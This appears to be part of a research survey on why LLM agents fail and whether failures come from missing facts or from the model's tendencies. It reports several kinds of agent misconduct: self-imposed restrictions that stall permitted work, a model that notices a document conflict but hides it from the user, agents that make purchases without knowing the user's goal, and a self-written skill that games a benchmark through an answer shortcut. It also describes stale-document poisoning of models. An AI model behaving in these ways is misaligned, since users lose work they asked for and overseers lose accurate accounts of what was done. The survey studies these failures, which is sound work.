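| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 71% |

The second prompt also included a warning that the document might contain errors. This is information about the document, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the instruction and how much from the warning.

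Telling a model to rely on its own knowledge works less well when a plausible passage contradicts that knowledge. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested this instruction on GPT-5.2 with multiple-choice questions. The model scored 89.2% when the accompanying passage agreed with what it knew, 71.8% when the passage was implausible, and 33.7% when the passage was plausible but contradicted what it knew. Models also had trouble setting their own knowledge aside. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage was implausible than if it matched what the model knew.

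The two studies used different models and questions, but other evidence also suggests that a full passage is more persuasive than a single sentence. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 small and open models on false statements about capital cities. Expanding the statement into a coherent passage made every model more likely to follow it. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared models before and after training to follow instructions (instruction tuning). The tuned models rejected a short false statement more often than the originals, but both versions followed a coherent false passage 88–100% of the time.

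In one of Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, switching between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course" changed by 95 percentage points how often Qwen3-14B relied on memory, though neither wording gave any information about the capital. A model's preference for documents over memory can therefore change with small differences in phrasing, so a developer should test it with the exact prompt that users will encounter.

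### False and outdated text

Because models readily follow documents, a document can mislead them as easily as it can correct them. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added a genuine but outdated document. In the main comparison, 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. Adding one outdated document per question also made 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers wrong.

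Telling a model to trust documents therefore improves its answers when the document is current but worsens them when it is outdated. In the same study, models followed up-to-date documents 97–100% of the time, so telling them to distrust all documents would lose many correct answers.

Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document with two different current dates, one before its advice changed and one after. The date alone made little difference, understandably, since an old document may still be valid. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47. Both models could use the expiry date once they had it, so their failure was largely informational.

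A model could at least warn the user when a document contradicts what it learned in training. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models false documents about questions they normally answered correctly. The models mostly adopted the false answer, except on one set of obviously false claims, and only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in their replies to the user. When a model detected the conflict but left it out of the reply, the failure looks dispositional.

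Labelling text as untrusted only partly reduces its influence. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) kept a statement the same and changed only whether its source was marked as trusted. A statement pointing to the wrong action lowered the models' score (a sum of log odds) for the right action by 2.08 when marked as trusted and by 1.10 when marked as untrusted. Untrusted text therefore still had about half the influence of trusted text, although the stated policy gave it no authority over the decision. Changing the label altered the agent's action in only 5.4% of these cases.

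### Instructions in long tasks

Instructions can also lose their effect while an agent works. On ToolPrivBench, Yang and colleagues found that a prompt asking for minimal privilege reduced premature escalation, but less so as standard tools failed. *LOCA-bench* (2026) reports that agents miss explicit requirements more often as their context grows. In one case, the instructions told the agent to keep the column names in an existing file, but it never opened the file and wrote its results under different names.

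Long lists of instructions also cause problems. *@skills* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best model followed 68% of its instructions when given 500 at once. It also cites an average performance drop of 39% when a task was spread over many turns of conversation instead of given all at once.

An agent's performance can decline for reasons other than the length of the text. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), each doubling of the number of dependent steps multiplied an agent's odds of success by about 0.64. Padding the context did not make this decline significantly steeper. When the context was shortened, each doubling of the steps multiplied the odds by about 0.50, perhaps because the agent lost material it still needed. These figures measure success at the whole task, and a longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake even if it follows every instruction equally well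 throughout.

A developer who sees an agent break a rule late in a task can ask it to repeat the rule. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) distinguishes between remembering a constraint and still being bound by it. If the harness has dropped the rule from the context, the failure is informational, and restoring the rule should help. If the agent can quote the rule but breaks it anyway, the failure is one of disposition or capability.

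More specific wording may help when a model faces a difficult decision. *The Troy Moment* (2026) gave agents programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. With a general prompt, Anthropic's Fable usually referred the problem to a human and then stopped. When the prompt included an instruction to stop if the tests were flawed, Fable more often stopped without first referring the problem to anyone. Both prompts offered the same actions, so the difference came from the wording.

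It is safer not to rely on the prompt for rules that an agent must never break. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes agents that move a robot arm around an obstacle. After hundreds of steps, the original safety instruction is tens of thousands of tokens back. Using a stronger model did not remove the problem. The solution was to store the obstacle's position outside the conversation and have software check each planned route before the arm moved.

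## Agents that do not look for what they need

An agent that lacks a fact can often look it up or ask the user. If it does neither, its ignorance is partly due to a tendency not to seek information, as with the agent that guessed the departure gate instead of reading the board. Supplying the fact repairs that one failure, but getting the agent to look should prevent similar ones.

### Facts never fetched and facts overlooked

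In about a third of the failures that *ACCORD* analysed, the agent had never acquired the information it needed. For example, one agent had to delete a payment card from every app that stored it, but deleted it from one app and assumed, without checking, that no other app had it. In 20 of 30 failures on household tasks and 10 of 30 on app tasks, the agent had seen the information but overlooked it.

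With only 30 failures per benchmark, the shares are uncertain by about 17 percentage points in either direction. A language model also chose a single main cause for each app failure, although some failures probably had several. The repairs that *ACCORD* tested are better evidence of what was wrong. One prompt told the agent to inspect content instead of assuming what it said, and another told it to survey its environment before starting. The full system added a second agent, which paused the first before any action that would change something, such as placing an order. The second agent reread earlier results, looked up anything missing, and blocked the action if the evidence contradicted it.

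| Version of the agent (GPT-5-mini) | Ordinary app tasks completed | Harder app tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| Prompt to inspect content | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| Prompt to survey first | 61.9% | Not reported |
| Both prompts | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| Both prompts and a checking agent | 78.0% | 62.6% |

Neither prompt contained any fact about the tasks, so the 18-point gain on harder tasks came from a change in the agent's behavior. Many of its failures were therefore dispositional, even where the immediate problem was a missing fact. Surveying first did not help by itself, probably because it is not clear at the start of a task which facts the agent will need.

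The checking agent, like a harness that reads the departure board automatically, makes the system act more carefully without making the first agent more careful. It also requires extra model calls before every change. Its success seems to depend on looking things up. When the agent only criticised its own proposed actions, without fetching anything, its score on the harder tasks fell from 42.0% to 40.1%.

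### Acting without knowing the task

Sometimes an agent does not know what the user wants. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 situations from the middle of household, science and shopping tasks and replaced each task description with "xxxx". The instructions let the model ask a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of its replies on household tasks, 36.7% on science tasks and 94.6% on shopping tasks.

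The agent acted most readily when its earlier steps suggested an obvious next one. On household tasks, it acted in 99.7% of replies in such situations, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. Some of these actions were harmless, since opening a cupboard commits the agent to very little, but others were not. After selecting grey on a page selling curtains, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the goal, took its own selection as a sign that the user wanted grey, and bought the curtains.

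A second experiment was more realistic because it removed or obscured only part of the task. For example, a science task might require an agent to use a red box if a result was above 150°C and a green box if it was below. The altered description used "the box" in both cases. An agent that asked about the missing requirement received the full original task, but in 1,849 of 2,250 episodes across five models (82.2%), the agent asked no questions.

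Not asking was often reasonable. GPT-5.6-Sol never asked on household tasks, yet its success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%, because shortened descriptions such as "kettle shelf" usually kept the essential information. Not asking did more harm on science tasks, where the model completed 126 of 150 tasks with the full description and 78 with the altered one. It completed 62 tasks with the full description but failed them with the altered one, and in 59 of those failures it had asked nothing.

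Some of the 62 are due to chance, since in 14 other cases the model failed with the full description and succeeded with the altered one. Asking questions helped, but the model did so in only 32 of the 150 episodes. When the experimenters blocked all questions, its successes fell from 78 to 53, so asking seems to have made the difference in about 25 tasks. Most of the failures in which the model asked nothing were probably both informational and dispositional, because either the missing rule or a greater willingness to ask for it would have been enough.

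Fine-tuning may encourage agents to act without looking for what they need, because a model in training can often predict the next recorded action from the previous ones without consulting the task. To test this, Liu and colleagues swapped in a new task that made the recorded action wrong and measured how often the model took that action anyway. For Llama-3.1-8B on household tasks, the rate rose from 11.1% after 20 training updates to 42.9% after 800. Training a Qwen model on examples that restated the task before acting did not solve the problem. In one case, the model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe and then put one in a drawer.

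Their remedy was to add a penalty during training. Let L be the model's average prediction loss on a recorded reply under the original task, and L' its loss on the same reply under a similar but different task. The ratio ρ = L'/L is high when the reply fits the original task much better than the other one. With ρ₀ as the ratio before training, the penalty is proportional to

max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

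The penalty applies only if the reply depends less on the task than it did at the start of training. The penalty raised Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5% to 47.6%. The gain is modest, but it shows that training can strengthen a model's tendency to consult the task.

### Similar scores, different failures

Two agents can do equally well overall and still need different help. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) simulates eight 60-day periods in which an assistant manages someone's housing, work, insurance and other affairs. Each period contains 24 problems that the assistant has to discover for itself. In one problem, an insurer lists a premium as unpaid although a bank receipt shows the payment. The assistant has to notice the conflict, consult both parties and protect the policy before a deadline.

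Six models attempted every period three times. Reviewers then assigned a main cause to each failure, except those caused only by ordinary limits such as quotas.

| Model | Problems solved | Failures: facts missing or not put together | Failures: poor choice of action | Failures: self-imposed restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.3% | 10.1% | 23.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 35.8% | 24.9% | 12.9% | 29.8% |
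| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 13.7% | 47.7% | 22.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.6% | 46.9% | 10.4% | 2.4% |

The remaining failures had rarer causes or records too unclear to classify. Fable and Qwen solved almost the same number of problems, but Fable was nearly twice as likely to fail because of wrong or missing facts. Their results differed on 150 attempts, of which Fable succeeded in 76 and Qwen in 74. Astra's higher score is harder to interpret because Astra ran in a different harness.

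The first category of failure includes both cases where the agent never looked up a fact and cases where it read the facts but did not connect them, so it doesn't measure reluctance to look. In a separate count, the agent had obtained the main facts before the deadline in 1,038 of all 2,096 failures (49.5%), which limits how much looking alone could achieve.

A model's tendency to impose restrictions on itself can create a false belief. An office rejected Qwen's request for a rent review because the evidence did not match the procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing, although the rejection had not mentioned one, and saved a note to retry once that record arrived. Five days later it was still waiting. Correcting the note should repair this failure, but the model might still invent conditions elsewhere.

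Zhang and colleagues tested that kind of correction by giving Qwen3-Max a note that falsely forbade contact with the people involved. The model made a permitted enquiry in 5 of 60 trials with the original note and 8 of 60 with a reworded version. When the note correctly said that the model could enquire but not make commitments, the model enquired in all 60 trials. It made no contact in 360 trials in which contact really was forbidden. Its failure to ask was therefore informational, although the experimenters had planted the false belief.

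In smaller tests, agents resumed tasks that had stalled. For two of three stalled runs, supplying the missing facts raised success from none of three attempts to all three. On each of two other tasks, a reminder to follow up or retry led to effective action in one of three attempts, but only one of those attempts met its deadline. These samples are too small to show which kind of help generally works better.

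### Seeing the gap and stopping anyway

An agent may detect that it lacks a fact and still not look for it. Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, gave Granite 4 Micro, a small IBM model, questions with three passages each. The model could stop or fetch more passages, up to nine in all. For 50 of the questions, the answer was not in the first three passages but would appear if the model kept fetching.

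The model stopped too soon on 44 of these questions. In 28 of them, it wrote that the passages did not contain the answer and then stopped. In 13 others, it mistook an irrelevant passage for the answer.

Sun's repair separated the judgement from the action. The same model only judged whether the passages contained the answer and how confident it was, which gave a score from 0 to 1. A fixed rule stopped the search if the score was at least 0.8 and otherwise fetched more passages. The system then found the answer to 86% of these questions, up from 12% (a table in the same paper gives 88% and 14%). The model could already judge the passages well enough, but it had not been acting on its judgement.

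As with the checking agent, this repair leaves the model's own tendency unchanged, because the harness now determines whether to search. It also causes some needless searching. On questions where the answer was already in the first three passages, the average number of extra searches rose from 0.10 to 0.62. On questions where the passage containing the answer was out of reach, the average rose from 0.14 to 1.66, while success rose only from 14% to 18%.

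The gap between judging and acting also appears in a larger model. When the task was "xxxx", DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted in 960 of 1,000 replies on shopping tasks, and in 920 of those it acknowledged that the user's requirements were unknown. GPT-5.6-Sol rarely acknowledged this, but it typically returned only about 100 characters of reasoning, so it may have detected the problem without mentioning it.

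### Steering agents towards their tools

If an agent looks things up too rarely, a steering vector might make it do so more often. The vector cannot supply the missing fact, but a search tool can. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, made such a vector by difference of means. From a few thousand questions, they compared those where the model was most likely to begin its reply with a tool call to those where it was least likely.

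Adding the vector to Qwen3-4B made it call a tool on 82% of questions, up from 7%. On 200 questions about obscure subjects, accuracy rose from 29% without searching to 56% with about 1.1 searches per question. Searching also improved the accuracy of four other models. Many errors on these questions were therefore partly dispositional, since the model could have found the answer with a tool it already had.

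The unsteered model already answered 29% of the obscure questions correctly, so searching was unnecessary for those. A larger share of searches would be unnecessary on easier questions, although the extra calls were mainly about obscure subjects. Even with searching, 44% of the answers were wrong. At high steering strengths, Qwen3-4B produced malformed tool calls, and two other models called tools that did not exist.

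Making an agent more likely to use tools may also make it more likely to use tools that do more than look things up. Chen and colleagues made their vector with a search engine, a calculator and a programming tool, but subtracting it also made calls to an email tool much less likely. Adding it could well make those calls more likely. A developer who wants more searching should therefore check that the agent doesn't also send more emails, since it cannot take them back.

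### From single requests to long conversations

Most steering vectors come from short exchanges, but an agent may be working with thousands of words of instructions, messages and tool results. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector still works in contexts this long. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. For example, Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function but replied in text when asked to "discuss" one. Their vector was the average difference in layer 24 activations between the two requests in each pair.

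On new coding requests, adding the vector always produced a tool call and subtracting it always prevented one. The researchers then used the same vector in simulated customer-service conversations with at least 5,385 tokens and up to 43 tools. Adding it produced a tool call on 70.0% of turns where the agent would otherwise have written to the customer, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of tool calls. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

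The vector therefore transfers, though it works less reliably than on the original kind of request. The 70.0% measures how strongly the vector pushes the agent toward calling a tool, not how often it corrects a mistake, since writing to the customer is often right, especially when the agent has a question. Gong and colleagues checked only whether the reply began with a tool call, not whether the agent chose a suitable tool or completed the task.

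They also found that much of the tendency to call tools comes from the prompt. With the full instructions, the probability of a call was 0.85 for a neutrally worded coding request. Wording such as "discuss" lowered it to 0.004, and removing the template that shows how to format a call lowered it almost to zero. A developer whose agent does not call its tools should therefore check the wording of the requests and instructions before looking for a steering vector.

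### Looking things up versus asking the user

A model can get a missing fact by searching or by asking, but a steering vector may increase one at the expense of the other. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to steer five traits separately in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk, and deference. For each trait, Yap trained a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder and converted the probe's weights into a direction in the model's activations.

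The autonomy vector had the clearest effect. Over 50 scenarios, it cut average questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. When the vector was applied at more than five times its basic strength, the model stopped making tool calls. The tool-use vector, at three times its basic strength, raised the average total of tool calls from 1.34 to 4.26 per scenario, and 88% of the calls made with it were web searches.

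All five vectors mainly moved the model along one axis, from acting alone to deferring to the user. This is a problem when the goal is to make an agent gather more information, because a vector that makes it search more may also make it ask the user less. That helps when the fact is on the web but hurts when only the user knows it.

The evidence for a single axis is weaker than it appears, because Yap mainly counted questions to the user and other tool calls. Yap also classed a run as deferential if it contained a question and autonomous if it did not, which made the two traits opposites by definition. These measures could have missed finer differences between the vectors. They also did not track whether the model succeeded, so they do not show how many of the lost questions were needed.

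A probe that predicts a trait well may not provide a vector that steers that trait as intended. The probes for risk and tool use read the same layer and predicted their traits almost equally well (R² of 0.795 and 0.792), but the tool-use vector made the model use other tools more, while the risk vector only reduced its activity.

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) more directly tests how models choose between acting and asking. In each example, the model should call a tool, ask for a missing detail, or explain that no available tool can do the job. If it should ask or explain, a second turn supplies the missing detail or tool, and the model should then make the call. The follow-up score counts an example as correct only if the model gets both turns right. The benchmark also includes longer conversations in which the tools actually run.

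| Model | Method | First action right | Follow-up right | Longer conversations right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 32.0% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| | Best steering result | 42.0% | 18.3% | 10.5% |
| | Prompt | 40.5% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 25.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| | Best steering result | 29.2% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| | Prompt | 41.0% | 20.8% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 38.7% | 20.5% | 0.5% |
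| | Best steering result | 46.3% | 26.5% | 1.2% |
| | Prompt | 65.7% | 45.3% | 1.0% |

Steering improved the first action in all three models, but a prompt always had the higher follow-up score. One reason may be that the steering vector stayed on for the second turn. A vector that pushes a model to ask will keep doing so after the user has answered, when the model should act, whereas a model following a written instruction can take the answer into account.

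Steering did slightly better than prompting in the longer conversations, but no method got more than 10.5% of them right. The scores combine all three kinds of action, so they don't show how well steering works for asking alone. The experiment appears to use a vector for whichever action is correct in each example. An agent in ordinary use would have to recognise when to ask, which is harder. All three models are small and fairly old, and newer ones may respond differently.

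### When asking does not help

Asking a question repairs a failure only if the question is about the missing fact, someone can answer it, and the agent uses the answer. If each condition independently has an 80% chance of being met, all three are met only about 51% of the time (0.8³).

Agents can ask for information they already have. In one of Sun's experiments, Llama 3 8B had to schedule a meeting, and the only missing detail was the meeting's length. The system identified what was missing and decided to ask a question, but it asked when the meeting should start, which the user had already said. Restricting its questions to missing details raised success from 75% to 100% on requests that lacked one detail.

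The person who knows the answer may also be unavailable. In OptionWorld, Gemini noticed that an inspection and a pickup overlapped, and tried to ask about them on day 10, when the contact could not reply. The contact was available by day 15, a week before the deadline, but Gemini never asked again. A stronger tendency to ask would have helped only if it had also made Gemini try again.

Zhang and colleagues examined 122 attempts at problems involving several parties in which the agent had the facts, consulted both parties and carried out an approved action before the deadline. The agent still failed to solve the problem in 28 of them. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of repair. A better measure is whether, by the end of the task, the agent has acted on the answer to each question.

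## Does the kind of failure predict the repair?

If the distinction between dispositional and informational failures is useful, diagnosing a failure should help a developer choose a repair that works better than the alternatives. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of claim on agents in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* They ran nearly 900,000 attempts at 1,872 tasks, labelled failures by cause, and checked whether the labels predicted which change would help.

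### Matching repairs to diagnoses

The tasks came from nine benchmarks covering trivia, reading comprehension, mathematics, programming, spreadsheets and office procedures. Each comparison changed one part of the system and kept the task the same.

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-sol |
| Skill | None, or one of three written guides added to the prompt |
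| Harness | A minimal prompt; then a fixed format for answers and tool calls; then error messages with up to three retries; then one revision |
| Budget | Low, medium or high limits on tokens, turns and time |

Qwen wrote the guides from training examples. It wrote one kind in a single attempt, revised another according to its scores, and based the third on lessons from successful and failed runs. On most benchmarks, however, the third kind was a short guide written by people, because Qwen's version did no better in a small trial.

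Jin and colleagues labelled 2,225 failures by the earliest decisive error in each. They finalized the labels and assigned a repair to each one before looking at how any repair had performed. They assigned a skill to procedural failures, in which the agent had the information but skipped a step or broke a rule. They assigned a richer harness to failed tool calls, actions on the wrong item and badly formatted answers, and a stronger model to faulty reasoning, missing knowledge and refusals to answer.

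These categories only roughly match the ones used here. Missing knowledge is informational, and most procedural and formatting failures look dispositional, but a failed tool call could be of any kind. The table shows how often each change led to success on 748 of Qwen's failures.

| Diagnosis | Failures | Plain rerun | Skill | Harness with error messages | High budget | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
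| Procedural | 53 | 9.4% | 20.8% | 9.4% | 3.8% | 37.7% |
| Execution, wrong item or format | 428 | 4.3% | 18.4% | 33.5% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Missing knowledge or refusal | 267 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 65.5% |

For execution failures, the richer harness beat the average of the other three repairs by 9.58 percentage points. This comparison is lenient because the average includes the high budget, which hardly helped, but the harness was still the best repair that kept the same model. For procedural failures, the skill beat the average of the others by only 3.77 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. With only 53 cases, all from one benchmark, the test could not rule out a useful gain.

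Using a stronger model worked best in every row, but we can infer little from this about the kind of failure, because replacing the model changes its knowledge, tendencies and skill together.

In a wider comparison, Jin and colleagues tried four repairs on each failure: another skill, another model, the richer harness and the high budget. In 59.7% of comparisons, none succeeded. Some of these may be capability failures, but a mixed failure would give the same result, because the study tried each repair alone. It did not test activation steering, so it doesn't show whether a steering vector would have repaired any of them.

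Whether an error was visible often mattered more than its label. On the reading-comprehension benchmark, the richer harness corrected 76.9% of Qwen's failures that had left an error signal and 1.3% of the rest. In one office procedure, the agent made a payment although a required condition had not been met. The harness had no error message to report, but a skill that told the agent to check the condition first helped.

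### Supplying the missing facts

Diagnosis and repair matched most clearly on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with no accompanying text. The best and worst models were 60.85 points apart, while no skill raised the average score by more than 0.13 points. A richer harness did not raise it, and a higher budget raised it by 0.10 points.

Jin and colleagues then tested Qwen on 300 questions, with and without passages from the web pages that the benchmark cites as sources. They also wrote Qwen a short guide with instructions to answer only from facts it recalled, and otherwise to say "I don't know" and suggest a search.

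| Condition | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15 | 263 | 22 |
| The guide, without passages | 6 | 45 | 249 |
| Passages with every question | 216 | 34 | 50 |
| The guide, with passages when the model asked | 180 | 54 | 66 |

This comes close to the counterfactual test in the definitions. As with the departure gate, the label depends on what counts as success. If the user needs the right answer, the failures were informational, since passages raised accuracy from 5% to 72% and the guide alone lowered it to 2%. If the goal is only to avoid wrong answers, most of the failures were both informational and dispositional, because the passages and the guide each removed over four-fifths of the wrong answers on their own.

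The last row is an imperfect test of making both changes, because the model received passages only when it asked for them. That is probably why the model did worse than when it received passages for every question. The search was also unusually good, because it covered only pages chosen as sources for these questions.

A skill, or written guide, can also supply facts if it contains them. A guide containing the answers to 90 other questions made no reliable difference, but one with notes from the source pages raised accuracy to 43.3%. When the researchers cut those notes to the length of the first guide, accuracy was 13.0%. A developer therefore has to check what a guide contains before treating it as a change to the model's tendencies.

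### Right answers in the wrong form

An agent can fail because of how it presents a correct answer. On the reading-comprehension benchmark, Qwen with a minimal prompt scored 10.7%, although 96.1% of its responses contained a correct answer. It wrote full sentences where the marking program expected a short phrase. An 18-word guide to giving the shortest answer raised the score to 76.9%. With the harness that checks the answer format, the same guide added only 2.2 points, because the harness had already repaired most of the failure.

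A guide can also cause this kind of failure. Jin and colleagues took a skill that Qwen had refined for itself and gave it unchanged to GPT-5.6-sol, a stronger model, on questions that require combining facts from several passages. The share of answers marked correct fell from 62.0% to 13.6%, but 74.1% of responses still contained a correct answer, compared with 76.8% without the skill. The skill made the model fill its answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts and checks.

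The richer harness did not help, and GPT-5.6-sol scored 12.2% with it. The harness asked the model to try again only if the answer field was missing or invalid, and it accepted the worksheet as valid. The failure was dispositional, and removing the skill would have repaired it, but someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model lacked the facts or couldn't combine them.

Higher scores can mislead in the same way. On the mathematics benchmark, one answer option recurred in 53 of the 124 questions and was correct whenever it appeared. Qwen developed a skill that included a rule for picking this option. Its accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on those questions and fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the rest, so the higher score came from a shortcut rather than better mathematics.

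### What a diagnosis adds to knowing the task

Most of the benchmarks had one dominant kind of failure. On spreadsheets, 587 of the 588 labelled failures were execution failures, and on reading comprehension, all 159 were formatting failures. The benchmark a failure came from therefore nearly determines its label, so knowing the label as well adds little to a prediction of what will repair the failure.

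Two benchmarks had enough variety for a fairer test. Jin and colleagues predicted which repairs would help across their 1,046 failures, first from the benchmark and the model alone, then with the failure label added. The label raised the AUROC by only 0.81 points, which could be due to chance. A measure that gives more weight to finding successful repairs improved by about 7 points. The labels seem to contain some extra information, but not enough to choose a repair reliably.

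A program that predicted the kind of failure from each task's text and then picked a repair scored 40.1%, lower than the 45.3% from using one good combination of skill and harness for every task. Better choices were possible, since picking the option that did best in one run of each task and scoring it on the other runs gave 49.2%.

Trying the alternatives on a small sample worked better and didn't require knowing why either model failed. The researchers ran Qwen and GPT-5.6-sol on 20 tasks from each benchmark, then used whichever did better on those tasks for the whole benchmark. This scored 57.4%, compared with 53.5% for always using GPT-5.6-sol, and cost 36% less, not counting the work of marking the sample.

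Diagnosis may be more useful when a developer can test the fix it suggests. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, built an optimiser in which one agent reads another's failed runs, suggests causes and rewrites the harness. The system then scores the new harness and repeats the cycle. It significantly improved performance in 16 of 21 pairings of a small model with a business task. On a budget-approval task, a small Gemma model went from 75.0% to 98.3% after the optimiser gave it a fixed plan, fewer tools and a check against duplicate messages.

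Of the successful changes, 81% addressed failures to follow instructions and 81% addressed missing knowledge, so at least 62% addressed both. Developers who sort each failure into one category and repair only that may therefore miss part of the problem. But the optimiser tests many changes and builds on those that score well, so its success doesn't prove that its diagnoses were correct.

### Failures by chance

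When a model succeeds at a task on one run and fails on the next with the same prompt and tools, both runs start with the same information and the same fixed tendencies. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) studied such cases in public records of 22 models that had each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 12.5% succeeded every time, 65.0% failed every time, and 22.5% had mixed results.

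The mixed pairs account for 782 of 5,237 failed runs, or 15%. More runs would raise that share, because a model with a 20% chance of success fails three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Stronger models were more consistent. Claude Opus 4.5 had mixed results on 47% of the tasks it solved at least once, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had mixed results on every task it solved at least once.

Lee attributes these failures to drift. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other model families, then measured how closely each run matched the list. Successful runs matched it slightly better than failed runs by the same model on the same task, but the gap was not clear until three-quarters of the way through. One unusual tool call also made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual.

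Drift may cause failure, but an agent that is already struggling may also start trying unusual tools. A gap that appears late fits both explanations, and Lee accepts that a third factor could affect both the choice of tools and the outcome.

Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that match the list least closely would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes that the restarted runs would match the list as closely as successful runs do. But a restart is a new run, and the average run in these mixed pairs succeeds 49% of the time, so a gain of 4 or 5 points seems more likely.

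Errors can also be divided into a systematic part, which repeats from run to run, and an incoherent part, which varies. If a model has probability p of success on a task, its error rate splits into a squared bias and a variance:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

If a model succeeds 70% of the time, its error rate of 0.30 consists of 0.09 systematic error and 0.21 incoherent error. If it succeeds 10% of the time, its error rate of 0.90 consists of 0.81 systematic error and 0.09 incoherent error. By the same calculation, variation between runs accounts for about 7.5 points of the overall 76.4% failure rate in Lee's counts, so most of the error was systematic.

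Whether an error repeats or varies between runs isn't enough to tell a dispositional failure from an informational one. A false fact, a fixed habit or a lack of skill can each cause the same error on every run. Informational failures can also produce errors that vary, as with the agent that guesses the departure gate.

It does mean that a repair should get credit only for what it adds to a plain rerun. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, apply this rule to repairs that replace one action in a failed run:

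net gain = P(success after the new action) − P(success after the original action)

In simulated customer service, a small Qwen agent succeeded in about half of reruns that kept the original action. A new action that leads to success 60% of the time therefore adds only about 10 percentage points to the success rate.

### How reliable the labels are

A diagnosis can't guide repair if different people or models would diagnose the same failure differently. Jin and colleagues had GPT-6-sol label some of the failures again without seeing the original labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

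κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On SimpleQA, the two sets of labels agreed in 89.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.77. On mathematics questions where the model gave only an answer, they agreed in 90.4% of cases, but kappa was 0 because both judges blamed reasoning almost every time and would have agreed about as often by chance. The researchers left the mathematics benchmark out of their tests of repairs.

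One author also checked 200 labels with help from an AI assistant. The author confirmed 119 of 120 on SimpleQA, where a simple rule separates wrong answers from refusals, but only 7 of 20 on spreadsheets and 3 of 15 on one set of procedures. The errors often did not change the planned repair. Among the cases outside SimpleQA with a clear cause, 81% of the original labels led to the same repair as the checked ones. The author accepted all of the assistant's suggestions, so the check was not fully independent.

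Another problem is that Jin and colleagues labelled only 56.5% of the failures they collected. The richer harness rescued 16.8% of the labelled failures but only 5.4% of the unlabelled ones, so their results describe failures that were easier both to diagnose and to repair.

Automatic diagnosis is harder still when there are many possible causes. *Diagnosing with Insights* found that the best general model it tested, GPT-5.1, attributed only 18% of failures correctly. A system that first organised each run into structured steps and checked them for particular faults did better, with accuracies of 28–54% on runs with planted errors. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

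Labelling each failure by what repairs it avoids relying on anyone's reading of the record, but the label then depends on which model carries out the repair. Liao and Liang proposed several replacement actions at different points in failed household tasks and let models finish the task from each. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 25 percentage points less often when they chose the action using the larger Qwen2.5-14B's results than when they used its own. The best point to intervene was the same for both models in only 32% of cases, compared with 62% for two halves of the smaller model's own runs.

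A fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model was an even worse guide. The original lost 55–60 points when its repairs were chosen using the fine-tuned version's results. The fine-tuned version no longer needed help in many of the places where the original did, so its results hardly distinguished useful repairs from useless ones. A label based on which repairs work therefore has to specify the model and its version, and developers should test the label again after further training.

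### Testing both repairs on the same failures

A better test of the distinction would try every combination of the two changes on the same failed cases:

1. Collect failures, and record the suspected kind and the predicted repair for each.
2. Return to the state before each failure and run the same model many times with no change, with the missing fact, with a change of tendency, and with both.
3. Repeat this with an irrelevant fact and an irrelevant instruction of similar length.
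4. Check on fresh runs whether the predicted repair works better than the other one.

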